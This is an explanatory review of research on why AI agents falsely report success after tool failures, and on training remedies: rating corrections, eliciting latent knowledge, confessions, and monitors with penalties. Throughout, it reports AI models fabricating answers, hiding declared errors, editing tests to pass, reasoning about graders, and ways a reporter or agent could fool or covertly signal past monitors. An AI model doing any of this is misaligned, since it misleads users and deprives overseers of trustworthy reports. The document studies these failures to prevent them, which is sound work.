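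OpenAI uses the term metagaming for a model's reasoning about feedback or oversight outside its given scenario. Researchers disagree about how clear this idea is. In the online discussion *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade*, a critic argues that a prompt contains no "scenario" beyond what its writer had in mind. The reply is that a model can still reason about monitoring and rewards not mentioned in its task. The method used by Højmark and colleagues does not depend on resolving this dispute, because they measure whether a model's behaviour changes with its beliefs, whatever it writes. Written reasoning can also omit thoughts about feedback or oversight. They cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where it wrote nothing about grading.

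### Failures that nothing marks

The next experiments give a simpler reason for many false reports, which is that the tool's response does not say that anything went wrong. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, for facts such as an account balance or the status of a flight. The model had to call a tool, which always returned something unusable. The team counted a reply as dishonest if it presented a value without a warning or gave a false reason for withholding one. These are the results with instructions to answer from the tool's output, based on 86 questions for each type of failure:

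| What the tool returned | Dishonest replies |
|---|---|
| A declared server error or timeout | 0% |
| Status "ok", but cut off before the answer | 3.5% |
| Status "ok", but empty | 8.1% |
| Status "ok", but without the necessary field | 14.0% |
| Status "ok", but out of date | 18.6% |
| Status "ok", but with a garbled value | 23.3% |
| Status "ok", but with the value redacted | 45.3% |

The average was 14.1%. The highest figures may overstate the danger to users, because a reply that repeats the garbled value "#Zx!!" as the account balance counts as a fabrication, even though it would be unlikely to fool a customer.

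Gemini 2.5 Flash hid none of its 172 declared errors, whereas the chatbot in the study by Williams and colleagues learned to hide an error that its booking tool had declared. If we treat these questions as independent, Gemini's true rate of hiding such errors is probably below about 2%. So if training on ratings has affected this model, it has not taught the model to hide declared errors as the booking chatbot did, at least for simple requests like these.

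In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) studied longer tasks with real files and databases. They ran four models, including DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on 30 tasks with different faults. Of 2,100 runs, 17.3% ended with a wrong or unsupported answer stated as fact. The rate was 38.3% when a tool returned only part of the data and 15.3% when the system denied permission. In one case, an agent that had received only half the rows reported total revenue of \$32,000 when the true figure was \$48,750.

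Because different faults affect different tools, the team also ran a more controlled comparison in which the same tool failed at the same point in the task and only the content of its response varied. Agents fabricated answers in 35.2% of runs with partial data, 19.8% with an empty result and 16.0% with an explicit denial. They rarely questioned what they received, repeating the call at most once in 91% of the runs with partial or malformed data. Removing the agents' written reasoning raised the overall fabrication rate from 17.3% to 25.6%, perhaps because they had fewer chances to notice that something was missing.

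All this supports the missed-failure explanation. An agent that adds up the rows it received makes an honest mistake, like an assistant that passes on a confirmation for a seat the booking tool never reserved. But this doesn't explain why agents still fabricated some answers after a clear denial. Llama-3.1-8B did so almost as often after a denial (33%) as with partial data (37%). Kaynar and colleagues stress that the fault matters more than the model, but their analysis attributes only about 6% of the variation in fabrication to the type of fault and 4% to the model, so most of the variation has some other source.

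### Visible failures and one added instruction

Models sometimes report success even when their input shows that a tool failed. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave six models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, 100 requests together with a record that plainly showed the tool had failed. People labelled all 3,600 responses. Without special instructions, the models falsely claimed success in 22.8% of responses.

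The rate of false reports depended heavily on the request. In the first three models tested, it was 85% when the user demanded a choice between set answers, and close to zero when the request was neutral, urgent or only mentioned an expected answer. Forced choices made up a fifth of the requests, so they accounted for about 17 percentage points of these models' average rate of 28.5%. Nearly all the rest came from requests to conceal the failure. The requests also differed in content, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of wording. Still, the models may have made many of these false reports simply to do what the user asked, which none of the four explanations covers.

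All three research teams then tried changing the instructions. They measured slightly different things, so the rates are comparable only within a study:

| Study | Added instruction | False reports before | False reports after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sethi and colleagues | Verify that the tool's result contains the answer | 14.1% | 6.5% |
| Sethi and colleagues | Write "OK" or "FAILED" before answering | 14.1% | 0.9% |
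| Kaynar and colleagues | Report unavailable data and never invent a value | 17.3% | 13.7% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Make no unsupported claims and disclose the problem | 22.8% | 9.3% |
| Zhu and colleagues | State the status, evidence, limitation and next action | 22.8% | 0.8% |

Asking a model to be honest helps most when it has detected the problem it should report. In the tests by Kaynar and colleagues, the honesty instruction reduced fabrication after a permission error from 15% to 6%, but when the agent received partial data, the rate went from 38% to 40%. One would expect this if the agent had not detected the missing rows.

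The status line works even for undeclared failures. It makes the model classify the tool's result before answering and, as Sethi and colleagues emphasise, gives it a permitted alternative to answering. The line also worked, though less completely, when they added it to the standard instructions of three commercial or open-source agent frameworks. With CrewAI, dishonest replies fell from 28.3% to 6.1% on the held-out part of the test set. When a model wrote "FAILED", its reply was honest more than 99% of the time.

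The two most successful instructions might also make a model reject good data. Neither study can rule this out, because every tool in both had failed. In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, the share of useful responses rose from 74.9% to 98.8% with the four-part format, but "useful" meant explaining the failure and offering other help. The labellers were not told which instructions the model had received, but they could have recognised the format.

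Kaynar and colleagues also tried checking the answers. A program compared the figures in an agent's final answer with what the tools had returned, and a stronger model checked for other problems and suggested corrections. Fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8%, and correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%. With partial data, fabrication fell only to 32.1%, because a total calculated from half the rows matches the rows the agent received.

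### Can ratings teach a default that one line corrects?

A problem can come from training even if adding one sentence to the prompt fixes it. Training on ratings changes how likely each reply is in a given context, and an added instruction changes the context. For example, a model might write long answers because raters preferred them and still write a short one when asked.

In the earlier RLHF calculation, training raised the share of false confirmations from 2% to 53%. If a required status line had reduced the starting share to 1 in 5,000, and training had multiplied the odds by the same factor of about 55, the final share would have been only about 1%. Requiring the status line would therefore have removed almost all the false confirmations, even though ratings had caused most of them.

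The calculation assumes that training favours false reports equally with and without the status line. If raters had rewarded models for writing "OK" after a failure, the line might stop working. Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot that learned to lie even though its instructions forbade it, so an instruction may be less effective if it is present while ratings are collected than if a developer adds it later.

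The fact that false reports are easy to correct isn't evidence that ratings caused them either. A model never trained on ratings might also fill gaps by default and stop when given a permitted way to report failure. The tool studies tested finished models without comparing them to earlier versions, so they can't show whether training on ratings caused the behaviour.

The tasks on which models make false reports are somewhat more informative. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an assessment from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes systems that oversell their work and claim to have finished when they haven't, mostly on tasks that are large, difficult or hard for a program to check. If models learned this habit from ratings, it would appear on such tasks, because raters would have missed the same failures. But a model is also more likely to lose track of what it has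 done on a large task, and a model aware of its grader would have more opportunity to cheat. The pattern is consistent with ratings as a cause but doesn't favour that explanation much over the alternatives.

### Why "deception" is disputed

Researchers sometimes disagree about whether a false report is deceptive even when they agree on what the model did. Park and colleagues, in *AI Deception* (2023), define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of an outcome other than truth. Like Steinhardt's definition, theirs does not require intent, so the booking chatbot counts as deceptive.

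Ward and colleagues, in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), say that a system deceives someone if it intentionally causes them to believe something false that it does not itself believe. They define intention and belief through behaviour, so the system needs no human-like inner life. Roughly, a system intends an effect if bringing about that effect is a reason for its choice, so that it might have acted differently had the effect been guaranteed anyway. For the booking chatbot, the test is whether it would still write the confirmation if the user were certain to believe the booking was made regardless.

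The two definitions divide the cases in this section differently. GPT-OSS-120B is a good candidate for intentional deception, because it described using the secret number as cheating and then wrote a summary of a legitimate search. An agent that reports the sum of half the rows is mistaken and has no intention to deceive. DeepSeek's estimate of 149 milliseconds might also be a mistake, if the model's behaviour shows that it relied on the estimate. Its claim that the script had produced a figure below 150 is different, because no such measurement existed. But we can't say that this claim meets the definition by Ward and colleagues without knowing whether misleading the reader was a reason for it.

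Users who miss their flights are equally badly off under either definition, but the distinction helps a developer choose a remedy. An agent that overlooks missing rows needs clearer error signals, but one that tailors its report to the grader may learn to exploit whatever those signals don't cover.

### Isolating the ratings

To test whether ratings cause false reports, an experiment would have to vary the ratings and hold everything else constant. Wen and colleagues came fairly close when they replaced their approval-based reward with true correctness, but their models had no tool failure to report. Højmark and colleagues changed what a model believed about its grader but did not vary the ratings used to train it.

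A suitable experiment could start with a model that has not yet trained on ratings. It would carry out several thousand tasks, such as bookings, in which tools sometimes fail and declare the error. The researchers would keep a fixed set of these conversations, including both honest and false reports, and prepare three sets of ratings:

| Condition | What the human raters see | How the ratings are used |
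|---|---|---|
| Chat only | The messages | Each rating stays with its conversation |
| Full record | The same messages and a readable account of the tool results | Each rating stays with its conversation |
| Shuffled | The messages | The ratings are reassigned at random |

They would then train copies of the model on each set, with the same algorithm and amount of training, and give the copies new tasks with declared failures. If false reports became more common only in the chat-only copies, the raters' lack of evidence would be the likely cause. If false reports increased equally in the chat-only and full-record copies but not in the shuffled ones, raters must have rewarded confident reports even when they could see the failure. An equal increase in all three would point to some other effect of the training.

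If the true rates were 2% and 6%, about 375 failed tasks per condition would give a conventional test an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The researchers would also need to repeat the training several times in each condition, because a single run might go wrong by chance.

The same copies could show what the ratings had taught. If the chat-only copies became honest after invented documents taught them that graders check tool results, the ratings would have taught them to attend to the grader. If they also began inventing instructions for programs that don't exist, the training would have strengthened a more general tendency to produce plausible answers. If neither happened, the ratings would more likely have taught a narrower habit.

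AI companies could run a cheaper test by giving the same failed tasks to checkpoints saved before and after a model's training on ratings. But a company may combine several reward signals at that stage, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. To attribute an increase in false reports to the ratings, the company would also need to train a version of the model without the ratings.

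## Can training allow for what the rater does not see?

A developer may be unable to show raters everything its assistant did. If it knew what they believed the assistant had done, it could take that into account when interpreting their ratings. Lang and Forré give the example of the robot hand that only seemed to be grasping a ball. Standard training rewards the pose in front of the camera because that pose got a good rating. A developer who knew the rater believed the hand was holding the ball could conclude that the rater likes grasping, and reward that instead.

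Lang and colleagues found that correcting for what raters do not see may not reveal what they value, even when the developer knows their beliefs exactly, because different values can produce the same ratings.

### One average, two unknown values

In the earlier booking example, a user who is 90% sure that a "booked" message is true values it at 7. This is an average of two outcomes they can't tell apart, a real booking worth 10 and a false claim worth −20. Suppose the developer knows the 90% figure and that an admitted failure is worth −1, but not what the two outcomes are worth. If $x$ is the value of a real booking and $y$ the value of a false claim, the ratings reveal only that

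$$0.9x + 0.1y = 7$$

Many pairs of values satisfy this equation, and they lead to very different assistants:

| Real booking ($x$) | False claim ($y$) | What training would favour |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −20 | Try to book, and admit failures |
| 7 | 7 | Say "booked" whatever happened |
| 0 | 70 | Avoid booking, and say "booked" |

The middle row is what standard RLHF learns, so knowing the user's belief does not rule out the original mistake. The bottom row is worse, because an assistant trained on those values would never book anything. That leaves the user 20 worse off every time, while the assistant that always says "booked" makes some real bookings. Lang and colleagues also construct a case in which some values that fit the ratings perfectly lead to worse behaviour than ignoring the rater's limited view does.

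Their Theorem 5.2 describes exactly which values the ratings leave open. Here $B$ is the operation that takes a value for every trajectory and averages these values according to the rater's beliefs, giving a value for everything the rater might see. The kernel of $B$, written $\ker B$, contains all the changes to trajectory values that leave those averages the same. In the booking example, raising $x$ by 1 and lowering $y$ by 9 is such a change. $\Gamma$ is the operation that adds up scores for individual states to give a value for a whole trajectory, and its image, $\operatorname{im} \Gamma$, contains all the trajectory values that can arise in this way. If raters choose as the model assumes, a candidate return function $\tilde{G}$ fits all their choices exactly when

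$$\tilde{G} = G + G' + c, \qquad G' \in \ker B \cap \operatorname{im} \Gamma$$

Lang and colleagues call $\ker B \cap \operatorname{im} \Gamma$ the ambiguity. If it contains only zero, the ratings determine the true return up to the constant $c$, which is again harmless. Otherwise, some false set of values fits the ratings as well as the true one, and more ratings of the same kind will not distinguish them.

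### When other logs supply the missing value

The paper's two software examples show both possibilities. In the NumPy example, a silent log could mean that NumPy installed quietly or that no attempt was made. The log's ratings reveal only the average value of these two outcomes, but the developer can work out the separate values from other logs. An attempt that visibly fails before Python is installed seems 1 point worse than doing nothing. Adding that point back to the rating of the log in which Python installed and NumPy visibly failed gives the value of stopping after Python. If the rater is 90% confident that silence means success, the silent log seems 4.5 points better than stopping, and dividing by 0.9 gives the correct value of 5 for NumPy.

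This calculation relies on the assumption that scores for states add up, so that a failure lowers the score by the same amount before and after Python is installed. $\operatorname{im} \Gamma$ expresses this restriction, which removes the ambiguity in this example.

In the CUDA example, a perfect model of the rater is not enough for training to allow for what the rater does not see. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant had arranged to hide errors. The algorithm can learn only the average value of these two kinds of success from the ratings, and no other log separates them. It could therefore give a very high value to success with errors hidden and a low value to open success. Training on those values would teach the assistant to hide errors.

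Lang and colleagues tested the correction with a simulated rater whose beliefs they gave to the algorithm:

| Task and chance of success | Rater's belief about a silent log | Standard RLHF | RLHF with the belief modelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% sure it hides a failure | Hides errors | Hides errors |
| CUDA, 10% | 90% sure it hides a failure | Attempts it openly | Stops after the drivers (best) |
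| NumPy, 50% | 90% sure it means success | Skips NumPy | Installs it quietly (best) |
| NumPy, 50% | 10% sure it means success | Installs it with a long log | Installs it quietly (best) |

The correction produced the best policy in three of the four cases. However, Lang and colleagues attribute the success with CUDA to luck, because the ratings were ambiguous there too. Only the two NumPy cases are left as evidence for the method, and they come from a tiny environment with a rater whose behavior exactly matched the model's assumptions.

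A company might not recognise the improvement. In the second row, the assistant that stops after the drivers seems to the rater to be worth −4.4, which is 5.4 points too low. The worse assistant from standard RLHF seems to be worth −2.5, so it gets the better ratings.

### When the assumed belief is wrong

A developer could resolve the ambiguity in the booking example by collecting ratings from a second group of users who have the same values but less trust. If these users are only 50% sure that a "booked" message is true, they would rate the message −5, which gives a second equation, $0.5x + 0.5y = -5$. The two equations have only one solution, $x = 10$ and $y = -20$.

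In practice, the developer would have to estimate each group's trust. Theorem 5.4 of Lang and colleagues shows that when no ambiguity remains, small errors in the assumed belief cause only small errors in the inferred values. The bound on the error in the values is proportional to the error in the belief, and the constant of proportionality is large if very different values would produce nearly the same ratings.

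That factor can matter a great deal. Suppose the second group is 88% sure and values "booked" at 6.4, but the developer thinks the group is 80% sure. Solving the equations with 80% gives $x = 7.6$ and $y = 1.6$. A false claim now appears better than an admission, so training would again favour lying. If the second group's true figure is 50%, the developer can't make this mistake as long as their figure for the first group is right and they know the second group is less trusting. The correction is therefore unreliable when the raters all have similar beliefs.

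*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) derives a less favourable bound in a related setting. The bound has one part for the error from too few ratings and another for the error from a wrong belief. The second part grows with the square root of the belief error, so halving it requires a belief estimate four times as accurate. Collecting more ratings mainly reduces the first part.

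A more basic difficulty is that nobody knows what raters believe about a complex system. Beliefs differ from person to person, and developers can't infer them from the ratings alone, because people with different beliefs can give the same rating. For example, a "booked" message also seems worth 7 to a user who is only 70% sure of it but wouldn't mind if it were false. Lang and colleagues note that earlier research showed an algorithm cannot learn both how a person makes choices and what they value without further assumptions.

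### Modelling beliefs about features

In Lang and Forré's later theory, raters hold beliefs about features, such as whether they have a seat. The developer then needs to estimate only how strongly the rater believes each feature is present, instead of a probability for every possible history. The ambiguity disappears if the model of the rater's beliefs is what Lang and Forré call complete, meaning that those beliefs, across everything the rater is shown, cover all the combinations of features that can occur.

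This suggests considering completeness when choosing what to show raters. A developer could show them simulated situations, or only cases they can judge correctly, because the theory doesn't require ratings of ordinary conversations. In the booking example, one clearly real booking and one clearly false claim would be enough to determine $x$ and $y$.

The developer would still need to know which features raters care about, and Lang and Forré concede that nobody has a list. They therefore propose using a model that "covers" the true one, meaning it can represent every combination of values and ratings that the true model allows. If a covering model is also complete, the developer can use it in place of the true one without knowing the rater's features. For example, if swapping left and right in the environment doesn't change a person's values, a model that assumes only this symmetry may be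 enough.

A model with more features is more likely to cover the rater's way of thinking, but it also leaves more values for the ratings to determine. Lang and Forré suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI model, on the hypothesis that a linear translation connects those representations to human concepts. Research on interpreting language models gives some support for this hypothesis, but Lang and Forré call their proposal preliminary and report no experiments.

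### A few informed ratings among many cheap ones

A company could also pay some raters to examine the full record, so that it doesn't have to model what raters believe. That is expensive, so the company has to decide how many of these informed ratings to buy.

Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, studied this trade-off on simpler tasks, in which a model sorts text into two categories. Accurate labels cost a notional \$1 each. Labels from a much smaller model, which made many mistakes, cost \$0.10. They trained Llama-3-8B on the cheap labels first and then on the accurate ones, with these results:

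| Budget | Best accuracy | Share of labels that were cheap |
|---|---|---|
| \$17 | 60% | 100% |
| \$65 | 70% | 100% |
| \$257 | 77% | 90% |
| \$1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| \$4,097 | 87% | 0% |

Buying only cheap labels worked best with a small budget, a mixture of cheap and accurate labels with a medium one, and only accurate labels with a large one. At \$257, nine labels in ten were cheap, but the accurate ones took about half the money. Choosing the examples the model was least certain about for accurate labelling may have raised accuracy from 77% to 79% at this budget, though the difference is within the margin of error.

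Larger models needed fewer accurate labels. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% on a set of exam questions after training on only ten accurate labels, the smallest number OpenAI's service accepted. If this also holds for ratings, a capable model might need only a few informed ratings to learn that raters want honest reports. But the model may already have been good at exam questions, and staying honest when other ratings reward dishonesty is a different problem.

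The small model's labels in this study also differed from a deceived user's ratings. They still pointed in the right direction on average, whereas users who believe a false confirmation all make the same mistake. In the booking example, suppose a reward model can read the tool's error and is trained on users' ratings of false "booked" messages. Uninformed users value such a message at 7 and informed users at −20. The average falls below the −1 for an admission only if more than about 30% of the ratings are informed. Adding a 1% sample of audited conversations would barely change that average.

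Fewer informed ratings might be enough if a developer trains on them last, as Mallen and Belrose did with accurate labels. The developer could also send conversations with a tool error to informed raters and discard the uninformed ratings of those conversations. This would work well for reported errors, but a developer cannot select conversations with failures that nobody has detected.

### The diamond and the camera

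The assistant may have the information that raters lack. In the booking case, the error is in the assistant's input, so a developer could ask it whether the booking succeeded. But it is hard to train a model to answer such questions truthfully when the people providing the training answers can be fooled.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, explain this problem with an imaginary vault that contains a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's defences, and people watch through a camera. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show after a sequence of actions. The system searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. It might find a plan that protects the diamond, or one that lets a thief take it while the camera shows a picture of the diamond still in place.

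To forecast the footage correctly in the second case, the predictor must in some sense represent the tampering. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a reporter, a component that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" Developers would train the reporter on simple cases where people are sure of the answer, and hope that it also answers correctly in harder ones.

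Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. A direct translator finds out what the predictor represents about the diamond and puts it into human terms. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the footage. They give the same answers in training and in other simple cases, but when the camera has been fooled, the direct translator honestly reports the theft, while the human simulator says the diamond is safe. If people make mistakes in the training answers, the human simulator scores better because it reproduces them.

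For failed bookings, a developer can tell a reporter that simulates the user from a truthful one by including failures in the training data and taking the correct answers from the tool's output. The reporter that simulates the user would get these cases wrong. The developer can't do this where no available record contains the answer.

The Alignment Research Center, which published the 2021 report, held a contest for solutions in 2022. *ELK prize results* describes 197 proposals, 32 of which won prizes, and gives counterexamples to the main families of proposals. For example, some entrants suggested rewarding a reporter whose answers differ between situations that look the same on camera. A human simulator can earn this reward by choosing at random among explanations a person would find plausible. Others suggested rewarding answers that help a second AI system predict what is happening inside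 the predictor. The reporter could then pass information to that system through its choice of words, or through arbitrary answers to questions people can't check, without making its answers more truthful.

These counterexamples show what could go wrong under pessimistic assumptions. The Alignment Research Center was looking for a method that works in every case it could imagine, and it did not claim that ordinary training would usually produce a human simulator. Its later *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* treats the problem as distinguishing predictions in which the diamond really stays in the vault from those in which someone tampers with the cameras.

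### Rewarding a confession separately

In 2025, Manas Joglekar, Jeremy Chen, Gabriel Wu and colleagues at OpenAI tried a more direct approach on a large model, fine-tuning GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, to confess. The model answers as usual and is then asked whether it broke any instructions or policies in doing so, according to DeepLearning.AI's article *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*. ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* reports that the researchers used ordinary reinforcement learning on a range of tasks. In 25% of cases, they trained the model on its confession instead of its performance on the task. An AI judge scored the confessions.

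The confession's reward depends only on its honesty and does not affect the reward for the task. OpenAI compares this to an "anonymous tip line" that pays people to turn themselves in and lets them keep what they gained (quoted by the software developer Willison, 2026). If the model lost its thumbs-up for confessing to a false booking, training would encourage it to deny the lie. Keeping the rewards separate removes that incentive, as long as the judge recognises an honest confession.

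*Split Personality Training* (2026), which proposes an alternative method, summarises the result as a low rate of false negatives, meaning cases in which the model misbehaved and did not confess. It is less clear how much of this came from the training. The confession training used standard environments that did not particularly encourage false confessions, so GPT-5 may have confessed fairly honestly from the start if asked. Barak, Wu and colleagues examine the effect of training further in a follow-up post, *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (2026), which they describe as more informal and speculative than the paper. They also make a first comparison with monitoring the model's written reasoning.

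Independent evidence suggests that simply asking agents could reveal a lot that they leave out of their reports. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) examined coding agents that had edited the tests meant to check their work. In 103 episodes where the agent's solution was nevertheless correct, an automatic classifier found signs in 66% that the agent had noticed a problem with the testing system. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, it found such signs in 38 of 39 episodes. Yet agents rarely reported the problem anywhere that a responsible person would see it.

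### Why confessing doesn't make lying unprofitable

The developer learns of a false report from a confession, but the user has still received it. The reward that favoured the false report is also unchanged. In the booking example, a false "booked" earns 7 and an admission earns −1. An honest confession would add the same reward, $h$, to both, so lying and then confessing would still earn 8 more than telling the user the truth.

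A developer might try to remove this advantage by deducting $d$ from the task reward whenever the model confesses to a false report:

| Message to the user | Confession | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Admits the failure | Truthfully reports no violation | $-1 + h$ |
| "Booked" | Admits the lie | $7 - d + h$ |
| "Booked" | Denies the lie, and the judge notices | $7$ |
| "Booked" | Denies the lie, and the judge misses it | $7 + h$ |

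When $d$ is above 8, an honest message earns more than a lie followed by a confession. But the model now has a reason to deny the lie. If the judge notices a false denial with probability $c$, denying earns $7 + (1-c)h$ on average, and honesty earns more only when $ch$ is greater than 8. If the judge notices half of all false denials, the confession reward $h$ would have to be more than 16. A developer with a judge that good could get the same result by penalising the false message directly.

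In this simplified model, then, confessions are most useful if developers leave the task reward unchanged and use the confessions for other purposes, such as finding faulty training tasks or warning users of a deployed system. Fixing a task after a confession could still reduce the model's future rewards, but the link between confessing and losing reward is much weaker than it would be with an immediate deduction.

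### What a confession can and can't reveal

Training models to make one kind of confession can lead them to make another. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) fine-tuned models on 770 examples in which they admitted factual mistakes they had just made. When questioned after carrying out tasks, the models then also admitted to hidden objectives nearly every time, even when they had been instructed to keep the objective secret or given a false one as a decoy. Without this training, questioning revealed almost nothing.

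The hidden objectives were written in the models' instructions, so the models only had to report something already in their input. An error from a booking tool is also in the model's input. A tendency learned from thousands of ratings isn't written down anywhere, so there is less reason to expect that the model can describe it.

Researchers also disagree about whether the same model should both do the task and confess. OpenAI trained the same weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) for both, which could in theory make the model worse at its main work. *Split Personality Training* puts the honest reporter in a small set of additional weights that are switched off while the model does the task. Developers can then make the reporter as cautious as they like without changing the deployed model. But any honesty the reporter learns stays in the reporter and can't improve what the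 model tells users.

Some confessions are also false. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) studied 14 models that researchers had deliberately given hidden quirks. Their confession rates varied greatly with the quirk and the wording of the question. A control model with no implanted quirk also confessed to specific, sinister-sounding aims, such as increasing users' engagement and collecting data. The details depended largely on what it was asked. A judge that rewarded confessions for sounding frank would encourage more false ones, so the judge needs evidence of what the model did.

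The trajectory contains the evidence of a declared booking error. The agent that added up half the rows of a sales table is a harder case, because it had not noticed that any were missing. If asked whether it had broken any instructions, it could honestly answer no, and a judge reading the same partial data might well agree.

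## Can a monitor that reads the full record make false reports unprofitable?

Confessions leave the reward for a false report unchanged. A developer can lower that reward with a monitor, an AI judge that reads each training episode and triggers a penalty when it finds misconduct. The monitor needs evidence that the rater lacked, such as the booking tool's error. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows that prompts, answers and the verdicts used in training are not enough to identify which approved answers are wrong.

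### How large the penalty must be

In the booking example, a false "booked" seems worth 7 to the user and an admitted failure −1, so lying earns 8 more. If the monitor catches a false claim with probability $d$ and each catch costs the assistant $P$ points, the false claim earns $7 - dP$ on average. Honesty earns more only when

$$dP > 8$$

To make false reports unprofitable, the penalty must be above 8 if the monitor catches every false claim, and above 80 if it catches a tenth of them.

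False alarms raise the penalty needed to make false reports unprofitable. If the monitor also flags honest admissions with probability $f$, an admission receives an expected reward of $-1 - fP$, and the condition becomes $(d - f)P > 8$. No penalty is large enough if the monitor flags honest admissions as often as false reports.

Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, measured both rates on a related problem. An agent had to match orders with delivery records. It could raise its visible score by dropping orders from the list or by marking orders complete without evidence. Kezendirane replayed the episodes to establish what the agent had done, then tested whether monitors could tell 14 manipulations from 35 honest failures. The last column applies their error rates to the booking example:

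| Monitor | Manipulations caught | Honest failures flagged | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, told which two actions to look for | 13 of 14 | 20 of 35 | 22.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, given a general definition | 4 of 14 | 0 of 35 | 28.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, given a general definition | 9 of 14 | 1 of 35 | 13.0 |
| Program with two fixed rules | 14 of 14 | 1 of 35 | 8.2 |

The sample is small, so these thresholds are rough. The top row also shows a drawback of a large penalty. At 23 points per flag, honest admissions would lose 13 points on average, and the assistant would have a strong reason to avoid both messages, perhaps by talking the user out of the trip.

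The program did best because its two rules describe exactly the manipulations in the data. Kezendirane also wrote episodes with a different trick, in which the agent raised its completion rate by completing orders nobody had asked for. Gemini usually described this correctly but flagged none of the 25 episodes in the final test. The Llama monitor flagged all 25, but its explanations described actions that had not happened.

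### Frequent audits and rare ones

Economists call $dP$ the expected fine. In Gary Becker's model of crime, a small fine imposed often deters as well as a large one imposed rarely, if $dP$ is the same. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested this prediction on language models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. During training, they used two stronger reward models to audit a random sample of responses and fined those that the ordinary reward model had overrated.

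With 2% of responses audited and a high fine, AI judges preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's 67.2% of the time, barely more than the 66.6% without audits. With 20% audited and a fine one-tenth as high, the figure was 71.4%. Wang and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the noise that rare, large fines add to training, because a few fined responses dominate each update.

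Some training algorithms also limit the effect of a large penalty. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has a model attempt the same task several times, subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, and usually divides the result by the spread of the group's rewards. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Audit Where Hacks Pay* that this division caps the effect of a penalty. Suppose a model fails to make a booking in all eight attempts but claims success each time, and the monitor catches one of the false claims. However large the penalty, the caught attempt scores about −2.5 and the other seven score about +0.35 each. Training then discourages the one false claim that was caught and reinforces the seven that the monitor missed.

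A fine of exactly 8 would also be too small in the booking example, even if the monitor caught every false claim. A false claim would then score the same as an admission, so training would neither favour nor discourage lying. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* recommends deducting twice the gap between the two scores. A fine of 16 lowers the score for a false claim from 7 to −9, which is 8 below an admission instead of 8 above it.

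In the paper's programming experiment, applying this doubled penalty while auditing only a third of the apparent successes almost eliminated cheating within about ten training steps. But this worked only when the audits prioritized problems that few attempts had passed, where an undetected cheat gains the most. With the same penalty and audit rate on randomly chosen problems, between 36% and 52% of attempts were still cheats near the end of training.

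*hacktrace* (2026), a study of cheating in code generation, also found that the size of the penalty mattered. Its detector ended cheating late in training when the penalty weight was 1. At half that weight, 94.8% of passing solutions still involved cheating, although the researchers measured this earlier in training.

Penalising whatever a monitor finds also carries a general risk of teaching the model to conceal its misconduct instead of giving it up.

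### Agent, monitor and verifier

A monitor can make mistakes or invent accusations, so a developer needs a way to check it. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception*, Li and colleagues propose training the monitor alongside the agent and having a third model, the verifier, check the monitor's accusations.

The agent carries out a task and earns the observed return. The monitor then reads the whole trajectory and either accuses the agent of something specific or reports no problem. A perfect verifier would score the monitor's report as follows, where $c$ is a positive constant:

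| What the agent did | What the monitor reports | Monitor's score |
|---|---|---|
| Deceived the rater | The deception, correctly | $+c$ |
| Deceived the rater | No problem, or something false | $-c$ |
| Acted honestly | No problem | $0$ |
| Acted honestly | An accusation | $-c$ |

The agent's payoff is its observed return minus $\lambda$ times the monitor's score, so $\lambda c$ is the penalty for a deception that the monitor exposes. A false accusation gives the monitor a negative score, which would raise the agent's payoff under this formula. In the experiments, Li and colleagues therefore count negative scores as zero when they calculate the agent's penalty.

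They look for an equilibrium in which the monitor gives its best-scoring report on every possible trajectory, including those with lies the agent never tells, and the agent chooses the best policy against that monitor. If the monitor didn't have to cover every trajectory, it could stop checking for lies when facing an honest agent, and lying would benefit the agent again.

Such an equilibrium always exists if there are finitely many possible actions and reports. For each trajectory, some report scores highest, so the monitor can choose that one. Once the monitor's choices are fixed, the agent faces an ordinary decision problem, which has a best solution.

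### When the equilibrium is honest

Theorem 1 states when every equilibrium has an honest agent and an accurate monitor. It assumes a perfect verifier, whose scores we write as $V^{*}$, and a policy $\pi_{\text{true}}$ that is honest and has the highest possible true return. As before, the evaluation error is $\Delta(\pi) = J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi)$. Every dishonest policy $\pi$ must satisfy

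$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\max_k V^{*}(\tau,k)\Big] > \Delta(\pi) - \Delta(\pi_{\text{true}})$$

Here $k$ is the monitor's report. The left side is the expected penalty, and the right side is how much more the rater overestimates the dishonest policy.

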